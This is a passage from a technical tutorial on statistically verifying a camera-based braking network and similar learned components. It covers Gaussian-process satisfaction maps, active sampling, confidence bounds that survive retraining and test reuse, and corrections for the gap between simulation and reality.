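With a λ of 10 millimetres, for example, the values of g at two rain levels 2 millimetres apart have a correlation of 0.96, so runs at one level help estimate g at the other. For levels 20 millimetres apart, the correlation is only 0.02.

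Bortolussi and colleagues first tried the method on a case with a known answer, in which events arrive at random and the property is that fewer than four occur in one unit of time. They simulated 46 arrival rates, and the table shows averages over twenty repetitions.

| Runs per rate | Runs per rate for the same accuracy without smoothing | True values outside the 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11% |
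| 5 | 20 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 34 | 4.8% |

The saving is greatest with few runs per point, but with only one run per point the band misses the true value about twice as often as it should.

They also mapped the probability that a simulated epidemic ends between times 100 and 120, as a function of its infection and recovery rates. With ten runs per point, the map took 1.5 seconds. A reference map with 5,000 runs per point took about 13 minutes, and the two differed by 3.7% on average. A map with that much error can show where a network fails often, but it can't establish that p(x) is at least 0.99 anywhere.

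The computing time for the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of points. *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (Piho and Hillston, 2021) cut this time by a factor of five on the epidemic example by summarising 400 points through 100 representative ones. *Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to more parameters and larger data sets, using approximations that run on graphics processors. Its method can also use a Bayesian neural network in place of the Gaussian process.

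### Choosing where to simulate next

If test conditions are spread evenly, many runs fall where the network almost always passes. Active sampling instead uses the current map to choose the next condition.

*Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) begins with systems that have no randomness once x is fixed, so every condition either passes or fails and the task is to find the boundary between the two. The program simulates a few random conditions and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values. It uses the predicted mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x) to calculate the probability of a pass at x, Φ(μ(x)/s(x)). It then simulates the condition where this probability is closest to one half, refits the process, and repeats until the budget runs out. To refit less often, it can choose five or ten conditions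 at a time, spread out to avoid near-duplicates.

One test of the mapping method used an aircraft autopilot that must keep the altitude within 35 feet of its initial value for 50 seconds. The conditions were the initial roll, pitch and heading, and the aircraft's inertia, with 937,692 possible combinations. After 100 random simulations and 400 selected by the method, the map misclassified less than 3% of the combinations on average. The map's error was 37% lower than that of the best competing method, which samples where the standard deviation is largest. It was up to 50% lower than the errors of two other methods, including random sampling.

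A second paper adds random noise, so that p(x) can take any value between 0 and 1. In *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017), the robustness values at each x follow a bell curve with mean m(x) and a standard deviation e that is the same everywhere. This gives

p(x) = Φ(m(x)/e),

and one run per condition is enough to fit the map. The program simulates next where a run should most reduce the uncertainty about p(x). On an adaptive controller with two unknown parameters, 450 simulations gave a mean error 35% lower than random sampling did. With the autopilot in turbulence, the reduction was 27%.

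The formula assumes that robustness follows a bell curve, which may not hold for a neural network. Suppose that under some condition the braking network has a robustness of 1.7 m in 98% of runs and −3 m in the rest. The mean is 1.61 m and the standard deviation is 0.66 m, so the formula gives 0.993. The condition therefore appears to meet θ = 0.99, although the true p(x) is 0.98. Counting passes avoids this error but requires more runs.

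Piho and Hillston's method uses passes and failures. They compared four ways of choosing 400 points for the epidemic map, using 2,000 runs per point as the reference.

| Points | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 0.049 | 0.151 |
| 100 on a grid, 300 at random | 0.049 | 0.210 |
| 100 on a grid, 300 where the prediction is most uncertain | 0.044 | 0.160 |
| 100 on a grid, 300 where the prediction changes fastest | 0.044 | 0.136 |

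The largest error was considerably smaller with active sampling than with random points, but only slightly smaller than with a regular grid. The comparison probably favours the grid somewhat, because Piho and Hillston measured the errors on a grid of the same size.

More recent methods also concentrate on the boundary. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) describes a method that fits a rough model everywhere, then refines it inside a buffer zone where the predicted margin is close to zero. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* presents a sampler that alternates between refining known boundaries and searching for new failures, and needs only pass-or-fail results. The paper applies it to a system that detects runways in images.

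### Where the bands can mislead

The 95% band of a Gaussian process contains the true value 95% of the time, averaged over functions drawn from the prior. For a single network with a fixed p(x), the band is reliable only if p(x) changes about as gradually as the prior assumes.

Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti justify the assumption by proving that the satisfaction function is smooth for Markov chains whose transition rates vary smoothly with the parameters and polynomially with the state. The proof works because the parameters change how probable each trajectory is, but not whether it satisfies the formula. In the braking simulation, by contrast, changing the light alters the camera images, and the network may misjudge the distance in one image but not in a slightly brighter one. Other random variation between runs may still make p(x) smooth, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

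Smoothness alone is not enough either, because a smooth function can be very steep. In the epidemic example, on average only 4.7% of the reference estimates fell outside the 95% band, but the map was consistently too low where the probability changed most steeply. Piho and Hillston acknowledge that the usual covariance function is best suited to very smooth functions, which satisfaction functions need not be.

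The engineer can estimate the length scale from the data instead of fixing it. When Quindlen and colleagues kept such settings at their initial values, the errors could grow as they added simulations. But the engineer can't detect a short length scale from the data if every simulated point looks normal. Suppose the camera fails when the sun is between 6° and 9° above the horizon, and the engineer has simulated only 5°, 10° and higher elevations, all of which passed comfortably. With exact robustness values at 5° and 10° and a λ of 20°, the standard deviation at 7.5° is at most about 2% of its value before any simulation. For given settings, the standard deviation depends only on where the simulated points are, so a failure between them doesn't change it. An active sampler would then run its simulations elsewhere.

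*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) reports a similar problem with a simulated driving function. A search based on the car's largest sideways displacement found the main group of critical situations but struggled to find a smaller group in which the driving function's solver failed. Alternating between displacement and solver status widened the search and found the smaller group with far fewer simulations.

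An active sampler favours conditions near the boundary, so the Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply to the runs it chooses. The Gaussian process can still use those runs because it models the result at each condition x separately from how often x occurs.

### Confirming a region with fresh runs

The engineer can get a sound guarantee by using the map only to choose a region, then testing that region separately. For the braking car, the region might be all combinations of rain and light where the map's estimate of p(x) is above 0.995. The engineer fixes the region, then draws new runs from the input distribution and keeps those whose conditions fall inside it. If 299 such runs all pass, p within the region is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence.

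This bound remains valid even if the map is badly wrong. A poor map makes the test more likely to fail, but the probability of a false acceptance is still at most 5%. Including 1,000 runs for the map, the total is about 1,300 runs, compared with 75,700 for the grid.

Control researchers apply the same approach, called the holdout method, to regions learned from data. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses it for estimates of the states that a system can reach. The method tests the estimated set on fresh, independent samples, counts the violations, and inverts the binomial distribution, as Clopper and Pearson did, to bound the probability of a violation. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) finds that this can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for a tight set, and recommends it when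 samples are easy to collect. Safe regions computed by neural networks may include unsafe states because of learning errors. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) likewise uses a finite number of samples to bound the probability of failure in these regions.

The confirmed bound covers only the average over the region, whereas the grid has a bound for each cell. If the network always fails in a pocket that makes up 0.5% of the region's runs, there is a 22% chance that none of the 299 runs falls in the pocket. A bound of 0.99 can be correct even when such a pocket exists. To get more detail with a moderate number of runs, the engineer can divide the region into five parts before the test and confirm the 0.99 bound in each at 99% confidence. This takes 459 failure-free runs per part, or 2,295 in total.

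If the test fails, the engineer can add its runs to the map and choose a smaller region. Testing the new region requires fresh runs, and the engineer has to divide the permitted chance of error among the planned attempts.

### Narrowing the contract's assumption

A map of where the network fails also shows how to rewrite its contract. In the opening example, the manufacturer could change the assumption from "visibility above 100 m" to "visibility above 100 m, and not heavy rain at night". The network then keeps its guarantee in 99.9% of the runs that meet the new assumption, and the new contract covers 98% of the runs that the old one covered. In the other 2%, the car has to rely on something else, such as its radar or a lower speed.

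Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, automated this kind of narrowing. One of their systems lands an aircraft using camera images, starting 2,300 m from the touchdown area. The contract assigns each true position of the aircraft a ball that must contain the perception system's estimate of that position. Their algorithm fits the balls to sampled positions and lighting conditions so that a required share of the estimates falls inside. It then checks whether the aircraft would land safely with *any* estimates inside the balls. If not, it narrows the conditions and fits the balls again, until it proves the requirement or finds a counterexample. The proof of safe landing applies only while the estimates stay within the balls. The analysis can identify conditions that may make landing unsafe, such as a sun low on the horizon.

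Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the share of estimates that fall inside the balls. The inequality holds for balls fixed in advance, but their algorithm fits the balls to the same samples it uses to compute the bound, so the true share may be lower than the bound. Computing the bound from fresh samples would solve this problem too.

A narrower assumption is useful only if the car can detect when it holds. A rain sensor and a clock are enough to detect heavy rain at night, but checking a condition such as "no white lorry in front of a low sun" would depend on the camera network whose errors the condition is meant to exclude. An assumption about speed should refer to the starting speed or the road's speed limit, which the network cannot influence, so that the network cannot pass vacuously by making the assumption false.

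## Keeping the guarantee valid after retuning and retraining

An engineer who finds that the braking network fails in heavy rain at night will usually try retraining it before narrowing the contract. Retraining changes the weights, which produces a new component with its own p. A confidence bound applies to one fixed component, and it holds only if the test runs are independent of how the engineer arrived at it.

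The zero-failure rule, for instance, relies on a network with p below 0.99 passing 299 random runs at most 5% of the time. This holds for a network that was finished before anyone drew the runs, but not for one that the engineer trained or selected using them. A network that had memorised the correct distances in all 299 runs would pass them whatever its p.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem for holdout sets, the data set aside to test a trained model. Developers usually use a holdout set more than once, and after the first use the next model may depend on the holdout data.

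### How testing and tuning break the bound

Suppose a team trains twenty versions of the braking network, each with p just below 0.99. It tests every version on 299 runs of its own and ships one that passes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

The team would then report 95% confidence in a network that misses its requirement, and nobody outside the team could tell unless it also reported the failed attempts. The danger is greatest for versions that narrowly miss the requirement. If all twenty had p = 0.98, the chance that any passed would be under 5%.

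Tuning on the test runs does more damage to the guarantee. A simulator generates its random choices from a number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same situation if the program and simulator are unchanged. Engineers like fixed seeds because they can replay a failure. Suppose a network with p = 0.98 fails in six of 300 runs, and the engineer adds the images from those six to the training data. The retrained network may learn to handle those six situations and otherwise behave as before. It then passes all 300 runs with the same seeds, which appears to show that p is at least 0.99, although p is still about 0.98.

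Test seeds can also leak into training by accident. The training software may generate its situations from seeds 0 to 9,999 while the test uses seeds 0 to 299, or somebody may use the pass rate on the test seeds to decide when to stop training. The safest precaution is to freeze the weights before drawing the test seeds.

Training that improves a network's performance in rain may make it worse at judging white lorries, so the old bound may not hold for the retrained network. Some teams may carry it over anyway. Unless new runs measure how much the network has changed, counting the old runs as evidence requires an assumption about the size of that change. The same applies to a Bayesian prior built from an earlier version's passes.

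### Fresh runs and an error budget

The simplest remedy is to test only the final version, once, on fresh runs. This takes 299 runs without a failure, regardless of how many earlier versions there were or how the team tested them. But if the final version fails and the team retrains it, the next test counts as a second attempt, and the permitted error has to cover both tests.

To allow for several attempts, the team can divide the error among them. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built this into software that tests each new version of a model automatically. For twenty versions at 95% confidence overall, each test may have an error of 0.25%. The twentieth version, like every other, then needs

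ln 0.0025 / ln 0.99, or 597 runs without a failure.

A team that doesn't know how many versions it will make can give version i an error probability of 5% / (i(i + 1)). These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many versions there are. The first version then needs 368 runs and the twentieth needs 900.

If the team tests every version on the *same* runs, the number of runs it needs depends on what the developers learn from each test. Renggli and colleagues count the possible sequences of verdicts. Twenty pass-or-fail verdicts can form 2^20 sequences, and a developer may respond to each with different versions, so the team has to divide the permitted error by 2^20. If the team stops at the first pass, a developer who is still working has seen only failures, so there are just twenty versions to allow for, as with fresh runs.

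Dwork and colleagues use similar reasoning in SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout set and stops after a chosen number of "yes" answers. If the team stops at the second pass, it has to allow for 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 versions.

| Test rule for up to twenty versions | Failure-free runs needed by each version |
|---|---|
| Fresh runs for each version | 597 |
| Same runs, verdicts withheld from the developers | 597 |
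| Same runs, stop at the first pass | 597 |
| Same runs, stop at the second pass | 831 |
| Same runs, every verdict shown | 1,678 |

The numbers for shared runs assume that developers learn only whether each version passed. If a developer also watches the failing runs, the count of histories no longer covers everything the next version may depend on. With fresh runs for every version, developers can study each failure and train on it.

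Fresh runs also take less computing than re-used seeds in a closed-loop simulation. Renggli and colleagues wanted to save human labelling, and they estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 test items in a day. A simulator supplies the true distances without labelling, but the engineer has to simulate each new version in full, even on old seeds. Testing twenty versions takes at most 11,940 simulations with 597 fresh runs each, compared with up to 33,560 on the same 1,678 seeds with every verdict shown. Re-use makes more sense for recorded drives, where each new test situation requires another drive.

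### Reusable holdouts and the Ladder

Two further methods let developers query the same test data many times and receive scores as well as verdicts. Both work by limiting how much the results reveal about the data.

In Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, the developer submits a model, and the program compares its average score on the training data with its average on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out. The number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that only a limited number of them reduce the budget.

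Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which a public leaderboard shows how well each entry does on hidden data. The Ladder publishes a competitor's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. It doesn't limit the number of entries.

Blum and Hardt showed why an ordinary leaderboard needs protection by attacking one that used 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. They submitted random answers, kept the entries that scored above 50%, and combined those by majority vote. The combined entry scored well on the leaderboard, although its answers to new questions were no better than chance. The Ladder's scores showed only a small bias under the same kind of attack.

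The proofs of both methods require very large test sets. The table shows how many runs are enough to keep every reported score within 0.01 of its true value with 95% confidence. The Thresholdout figures use the smallest possible budget, and the first row applies Hoeffding's inequality to versions chosen before the test.

| Method | 20 versions | 1 million versions |
|---|---|---|
| Versions fixed in advance | 33,000 | 88,000 |
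| Ladder | 34 million | 71 million |
| Thresholdout | 113 million | 280 million |

Going from twenty versions to a million little more than doubles the number of runs, which makes these methods attractive for a competition with thousands of entries. But even twenty versions require too many runs for a braking network. The figures come from worst-case proofs, and both methods may need far fewer runs in practice, but an engineer who relies on that can't cite the proof. A tolerance of 0.01 is also too coarse for θ = 0.99, and reducing it to 0.001 would raise the Ladder's requirement for twenty versions to about 42 billion runs. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the requirement grows in proportion to the number of accounts if one competitor holds several.

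### Paired runs after a small change

If the retrained network behaves almost like the old one, the engineer can measure the difference directly. Both versions run on the same fresh seeds, and the engineer counts the runs that the old version passes and the new one fails. If b is the probability of such a run, then

p_new = p_old − b + P(old fails, new passes) ≥ p_old − b.

An upper bound on b therefore turns the old guarantee into a weaker one for the new network.

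Suppose the old network passed 99,200 of 100,000 runs. With 97.5% confidence, its p is at least 0.9914. After retraining, the engineer draws 5,000 new seeds and simulates both versions on each. Both fail in 40 runs. They fail in the same 39, while one run has gone from pass to fail and another from fail to pass. With one harmful change in 5,000, b is at most 0.0011 with 97.5% confidence. The two permitted errors add up to 5%, so with 95% confidence

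p_new ≥ 0.9914 − 0.0011 = 0.9903.

The manufacturer can accept the new network at θ = 0.99. The new network's own 5,000 runs, with 40 failures, would not have been enough, because they give a 95% lower bound of only 0.9896. If the new network's p is 0.992, a direct test needs about 19,000 runs for a 90% chance of acceptance, whereas the paired test took 10,000 simulations. The engineer has to decide in advance which of the two bounds to use.

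The saving depends on the 100,000 earlier runs. If the old network had passed only 299 runs, its bound would be exactly 0.99 and any positive limit on b would put the new bound below θ. Each update also uses up some of the margin. In the example, only 0.0003 is left above θ, so the next update will probably require another long test.

Pairing works best if the simulator draws the weather, the lead car's braking delay and the image noise from separate streams of random numbers. With a single stream, if the new network braked earlier, it could shift all later draws, and the two runs would soon have little in common. The bound on b would still be valid, but more verdicts would differ by chance.

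Renggli and colleagues apply the same idea to prediction accuracy. They wanted to estimate how much better each of 32 new models was than its predecessor, to within one percentage point and with 99.99% reliability. This took 267,385 labelled items in general, but about 29,000 when at most a tenth of the predictions had changed. Changed predictions can be counted without labels by comparing the two models' outputs. For the braking network, however, comparing outputs on recorded images would not bound b, because b refers to closed-loop runs.

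Other researchers reuse proofs instead of test results. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) belongs to a line of research that includes incremental verification, which adapts the proof for one network to a slightly altered one. *VeRecycle* (2025) starts from a neural certificate, a learned function used to prove a bound on the probability that a system behaves correctly. If the system's dynamics change in only one region, VeRecycle determines which guarantees still hold, using about a thousandth of the computation needed to certify everything again. Retraining a camera network can change its output for any image, so it rarely meets VeRecycle's condition that the change is local.

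*Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) checks a learned update while the network is in use. For each input, the method calculates an upper limit on how much worse the updated version could be than the deployed one, and uses the deployed version if the limit is too high. In a test on 2,048 calls, the actual harm never exceeded the limit, which was typically about 1.6 times the actual harm. A braking system with such a fallback could keep most of its old guarantee without a new test campaign, but only if someone can derive a limit that covers the network's effect on the whole run.

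### Whether re-use does harm in practice

Many machine-learning researchers consider these precautions excessive, because the field has re-used its test sets for years and still made progress. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. If later models had only adapted to the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images rather than to re-use.

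Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle competitions, comparing the public scores, which competitors saw throughout, with scores on a second test set that the organisers used only once. Any effect of re-use on accuracy was usually below one percentage point, except in a few unusual competitions, such as one with a public test set of only 90 items. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers a partial explanation, which is that modern image classifiers make much the same mistakes, so testing many of them is like testing fewer distinct models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues more generally that benchmarks have worked despite worries such as test-set re-use.

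The evidence on automated tuning is less reassuring. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn let a program try 250 model settings in turn, choosing each based on earlier results. On 29 two-class data sets, the selected model's accuracy was on average 3.3 percentage points lower on fresh data than on the tuning data. The program's later suggestions were also increasingly tailored to the tuning data in 41 of 48 classification data sets. Most of these tuning sets had 500 items or fewer, which is about the size of a typical zero-failure test.

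These findings don't carry over well to a required probability near 1. An error of one percentage point is negligible when the best ImageNet model scores 83%, but at θ = 0.99 it equals the entire allowed failure rate. A stable ranking doesn't help either, because the manufacturer needs to know whether p reaches θ, not which version is best. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled even though it kept first place. Recht and colleagues attribute that fall to the images, but it shows how misleading a score near 100% can be about the failure rate.

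One argument for high thresholds comes from *Model Similarity*, which notes that more accurate models allow more re-use before overfitting because their scores vary less by chance. With 300 runs, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points at p = 0.5 and 0.6 at p = 0.99, but 0.6 points is still more than half of the permitted failure rate.

Competitors on Kaggle also saw only their scores, whereas engineers who test a braking network replay its failures and train on them. The engineers can safely reuse seeds to compare versions and find faults, since a misleading comparison at that stage wastes little more than time, but the acceptance test needs seeds that nobody has used before.

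## From the simulator to the real system

All the bounds so far concern simulated runs. The manufacturer wants to know p_real, the probability that a run on the road satisfies the contract. If p_sim is the same probability in the simulator and p̂ is the engineer's estimate of it, the total error has two parts:

p̂ − p_real = (p̂ − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real).

The first part is statistical error, which shrinks as the engineer adds runs. The second comes from the simulation gap and stays the same however many runs there are. Suppose the simulator renders rain too faintly, so that the braking network meets its contract in 99.5% of simulated runs but only 97% of real ones. (The share of rainy runs is the same in both, since a wrong mix of situations is a separate error.) A million simulated runs then put p_sim between 0.9949 and 0.9951 with 95% confidence. An engineer who assumed that this interval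 also held on the road would accept a network that fails three times as often as θ = 0.99 allows.

### A bound that depends on a distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

d = max |P_real(E) − P_sim(E)|, over all sets of runs E.

The runs that satisfy the contract are one such set, so

|p_real − p_sim| ≤ d.

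If p_sim is 0.999 and d is 0.01, p_real is at least 0.989, which is just too low for the manufacturer. If the engineer knows d, subtracting it from a 95% lower bound on p_sim gives a 95% lower bound on p_real. With d = 0.01, however, no amount of simulation can show that p_real is above 0.99, because p_sim cannot exceed 1. To show a failure probability below one in a million, the engineer would need a d below one in a million.

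The engineer can hardly ever measure d for camera images. If a run is equally likely to be real or simulated, the best possible detector can tell which it is with probability (1 + d)/2. When d is 0.01, that probability is 50.5%, so simulated video would have to be almost impossible to tell from real video. Rendered images usually differ visibly from photographs, which puts d close to 1 and makes the inequality useless.

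Counting how often each image occurs does not work either, because two sets of recordings from the same road will have no image in common. The comparison then gives a distance of 1 even though the distributions are identical. Training a classifier to separate real from simulated images is more informative, but the bound on p_real needs an upper limit on d, and the classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit because a better classifier may exist.

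The inequality is also pessimistic, since d includes differences that have no effect on the network. The engineer can reduce d by comparing less of each run. If the comparison covers only the distance error in each frame, differences between images count only if they change that error. If it covers only the verdict, d equals |p_real − p_sim|, but the engineer then needs real runs to measure it.

### Where the gap comes from

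Rendering is a particular problem for learned components. A camera network may have learned to use the texture of the asphalt, which would not affect a hand-written rule that brakes when the radar reads less than 20 m. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* warns that even small rendering details could change what a perception system does, and that their effect is hard to quantify. In the same paper's comparison of a simulated car with a real one, the simulated laser scanner returned fewer points, and the driving software ran on different computers, which changed its timing. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not capture the effect of a slight slope.

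Real road users also behave differently from simulated ones. In the Scenic program for the braking car, the vehicle ahead follows its lane and then brakes fully. A real driver might slow down gradually or swerve.

When the researchers ran the same simulation five times, the car took noticeably different paths. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from the driving software or its connection to the simulator. Near the contract's limit, this variation can turn a pass into a failure on identical inputs. The count of passes is still valid, because the variation is one more source of randomness in each run. But if the variation depends on how busy the computer is, p_sim on a busy server may differ from p_sim on the car's own hardware, and replaying a seed may not reproduce a failure.

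### Simulation against a test track

The same researchers tested how well simulation predicted the behaviour of a real car at a closed site in California. The car used Apollo, an open-source driving program, to turn right at a junction while a dummy pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian. The researchers built a digital copy of the site and simulated 1,294 variations, of which 2% broke the rule. They then chose seven variations and ran them 23 times at the real site.

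| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distances on the track (m) | Track runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

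The simulator was useful for identifying dangerous cases. The two cases that had failed in simulation broke the rule in five of eight track runs, including one collision, while the other five cases broke it in one of 15. Distances in simulation and on the track agreed much less well, and M3 came close to a collision on the track although it had passed comfortably in simulation.

These fractions do not estimate p_real, because the researchers picked the cases instead of drawing them at random. Even 15 independent random runs with one failure would give a 95% lower bound on p_real of only 0.72. Collecting more data this way is slow, since eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs.

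The researchers also considered transferring a guarantee directly from simulation to reality. If every real run stays within a known distance of its simulated counterpart, a simulated run whose robustness value is larger than that distance will pass in reality too. They used the Skorokhod metric to measure the largest deviation in position or timing between two trajectories. It was 5 to 11 metres or seconds between track and simulation, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The largest simulated robustness value among the seven cases was 3.45 m, so none exceeded the deviation between track and simulation. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees by itself.

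### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

A tester can also measure how far the simulator's pass rate is off, using a small number of real runs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, did this for robot arms that pick up objects. Their method, SureSim, pairs each of n real trials with a simulated trial of the same object in the same position. The tester also simulates N further trials that have no real counterpart. Let Yᵢ be the real score in pair i, fᵢ the simulated score in that pair, and f′ⱼ the score in further simulation j. The estimate is

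p̂_real = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ f′ⱼ.

The first term, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error across the pairs. The second is the ordinary simulated estimate. On average, the terms equal p_real − p_sim and p_sim, so their sum equals p_real on average, however bad the simulator is. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Astronomers can also use it to combine a few galaxies classified by people with many classified by a computer.

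A poor simulator therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When the paired and further trials are independent, the variance is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

The tester can make the second term negligible by adding simulations. Pairing then helps only if the differences Y − f vary less than the real scores. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, this requires their correlation ρ to exceed one half.

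Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related technique called control variates, which multiplies every simulated score by a factor β:

p̂_real = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − βfᵢ) + (β/N) Σ f′ⱼ.

The best choice is β = N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), which gives a variance of

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)).

If the simulator's results don't help predict the real ones, β is zero and the estimate is the average of the real trials. In theory, control variates are therefore never less precise than real trials alone, but the tester has to estimate β from the pairs, which adds some error.

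### How many real trials pairing saves

The correlations and variances in the table come from the robot experiments of Badithela and colleagues. The last two columns, calculated from these values with the variance formulas, show roughly how many pairs would be as precise as 100 real trials alone, given unlimited simulations. One policy was trained only to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The other, π₀, is a general-purpose policy.

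| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Pairs, prediction-powered | Pairs, control variates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 52 | 51 |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 65 | 65 |
| π₀, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 207 | 100 |
| π₀, a second simulator replacing the real robot | 0.97 | 0.116 | 0.006 | 5 | 5 |

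In the third row, the real robot scored 0.98 out of 1 on average, and the simulator could not predict the few trials that went less well. Correcting for the simulator's errors added more noise than it removed, so prediction-powered inference would need twice as many real trials as ordinary testing. The last row shows how much pairing could save with a nearly perfect simulator, but the two simulators compared there differed only in lighting.

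To find the number of pairs n that matches m real trials when the number of further simulations is limited, Luo and colleagues give the formula

n = ½ × [m − N + √((N − m)² + 4mN(1 − ρ²))].

With m = 100 and N = 2,000, the first two tests need 52 and 67 pairs, so 2,000 simulations are almost as good as an unlimited number.

The savings in the experiments were smaller. With 60 pairs and 90% confidence, SureSim saved a little over 25% of real trials for the tomato policy and over 20% for π₀ in four positions. It saved none in the three easier positions. The formulas compare variances, whereas SureSim computes sound confidence intervals. Real scores lie between 0 and 1, but the differences can lie between −1 and 1, and a sound interval has to allow for that wider range.

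Control variates can produce narrower intervals, but Badithela and colleagues point out that these intervals may not reach their stated confidence. Their width depends on a variance estimated from a small number of pairs, and an estimate that is too low makes the interval too narrow. In a test with one simulator standing in for the real robot, the intervals appeared to become less reliable as the number of simulations grew. The test used only 400 held-out trials to approximate the true average, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

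The tester can sometimes raise the correlation between simulated and real scores without running more real trials. SureSim gives the policy the same random seed in the real and simulated trials of each pair, and averages 20 simulations from starting positions within a 2 cm square. Luo and colleagues train a model to predict the real score from simulated scores and features of the situation. If this model trains on some of the pairs, the tester can't also use those pairs in the estimate.

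The further simulations must come from the same distribution as the pairs. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects but took the objects for the further simulations from an online collection. For π₀ in four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 in the pairs and 0.772 in the further simulations. The prediction-powered formula therefore turns a real average of 0.825 into an estimate of 0.777. If the online objects were harder to pick up, this estimate is too low, and the confidence level does not account for that error.

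*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulator results with confidence sequences, so that a tester can stop after any real trial. Chen and Weng have so far tried the method on synthetic examples.

### Predicting averages and predicting failures

Reports of very high correlations between simulation and reality often concern learned world models rather than conventional simulators. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's camera would show after each action. The test ran each of six policies in the same 90 sessions, and GPT-5 judged from the generated videos whether each attempt had succeeded. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983.

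That figure compares six averages, but the savings from pairing depend on whether the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual trials of a single policy. A simulator could give every policy the right success rate but choose the failing trials at random. Its correlation with the real system would then be close to 1 across policies but zero across trials.

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) also compares averages. With 200 simulated starting states, the confidence intervals became much narrower and the estimated correlation with real success rates stabilized. Such a simulator can help a laboratory choose between policies, even if it can't predict which real trials will fail.

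### Pairing when failures are rare

For a network near θ = 0.99, how much control variates reduce the number of real runs needed depends on how often the simulator reproduces the real failures. Suppose the braking network fails in 1% of real runs and 1% of simulated ones. If half of the real failures also occur in the paired simulation, ρ is 0.49 and about a quarter fewer real runs are needed. If 90% do, ρ is 0.90 and the reduction is 81%.

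These savings apply to estimating p_real. They do not reduce the 299 real runs that the zero-failure rule requires, because the simulator might match the real system on every run except those where the real system fails.

Pairing becomes useful when real failures occur and the simulator reproduces them. The inequality for retrained networks also applies here, with the simulator in place of the old network. If b is the probability that the network passes a situation in simulation but fails it on the road, then

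p_real ≥ p_sim − b.

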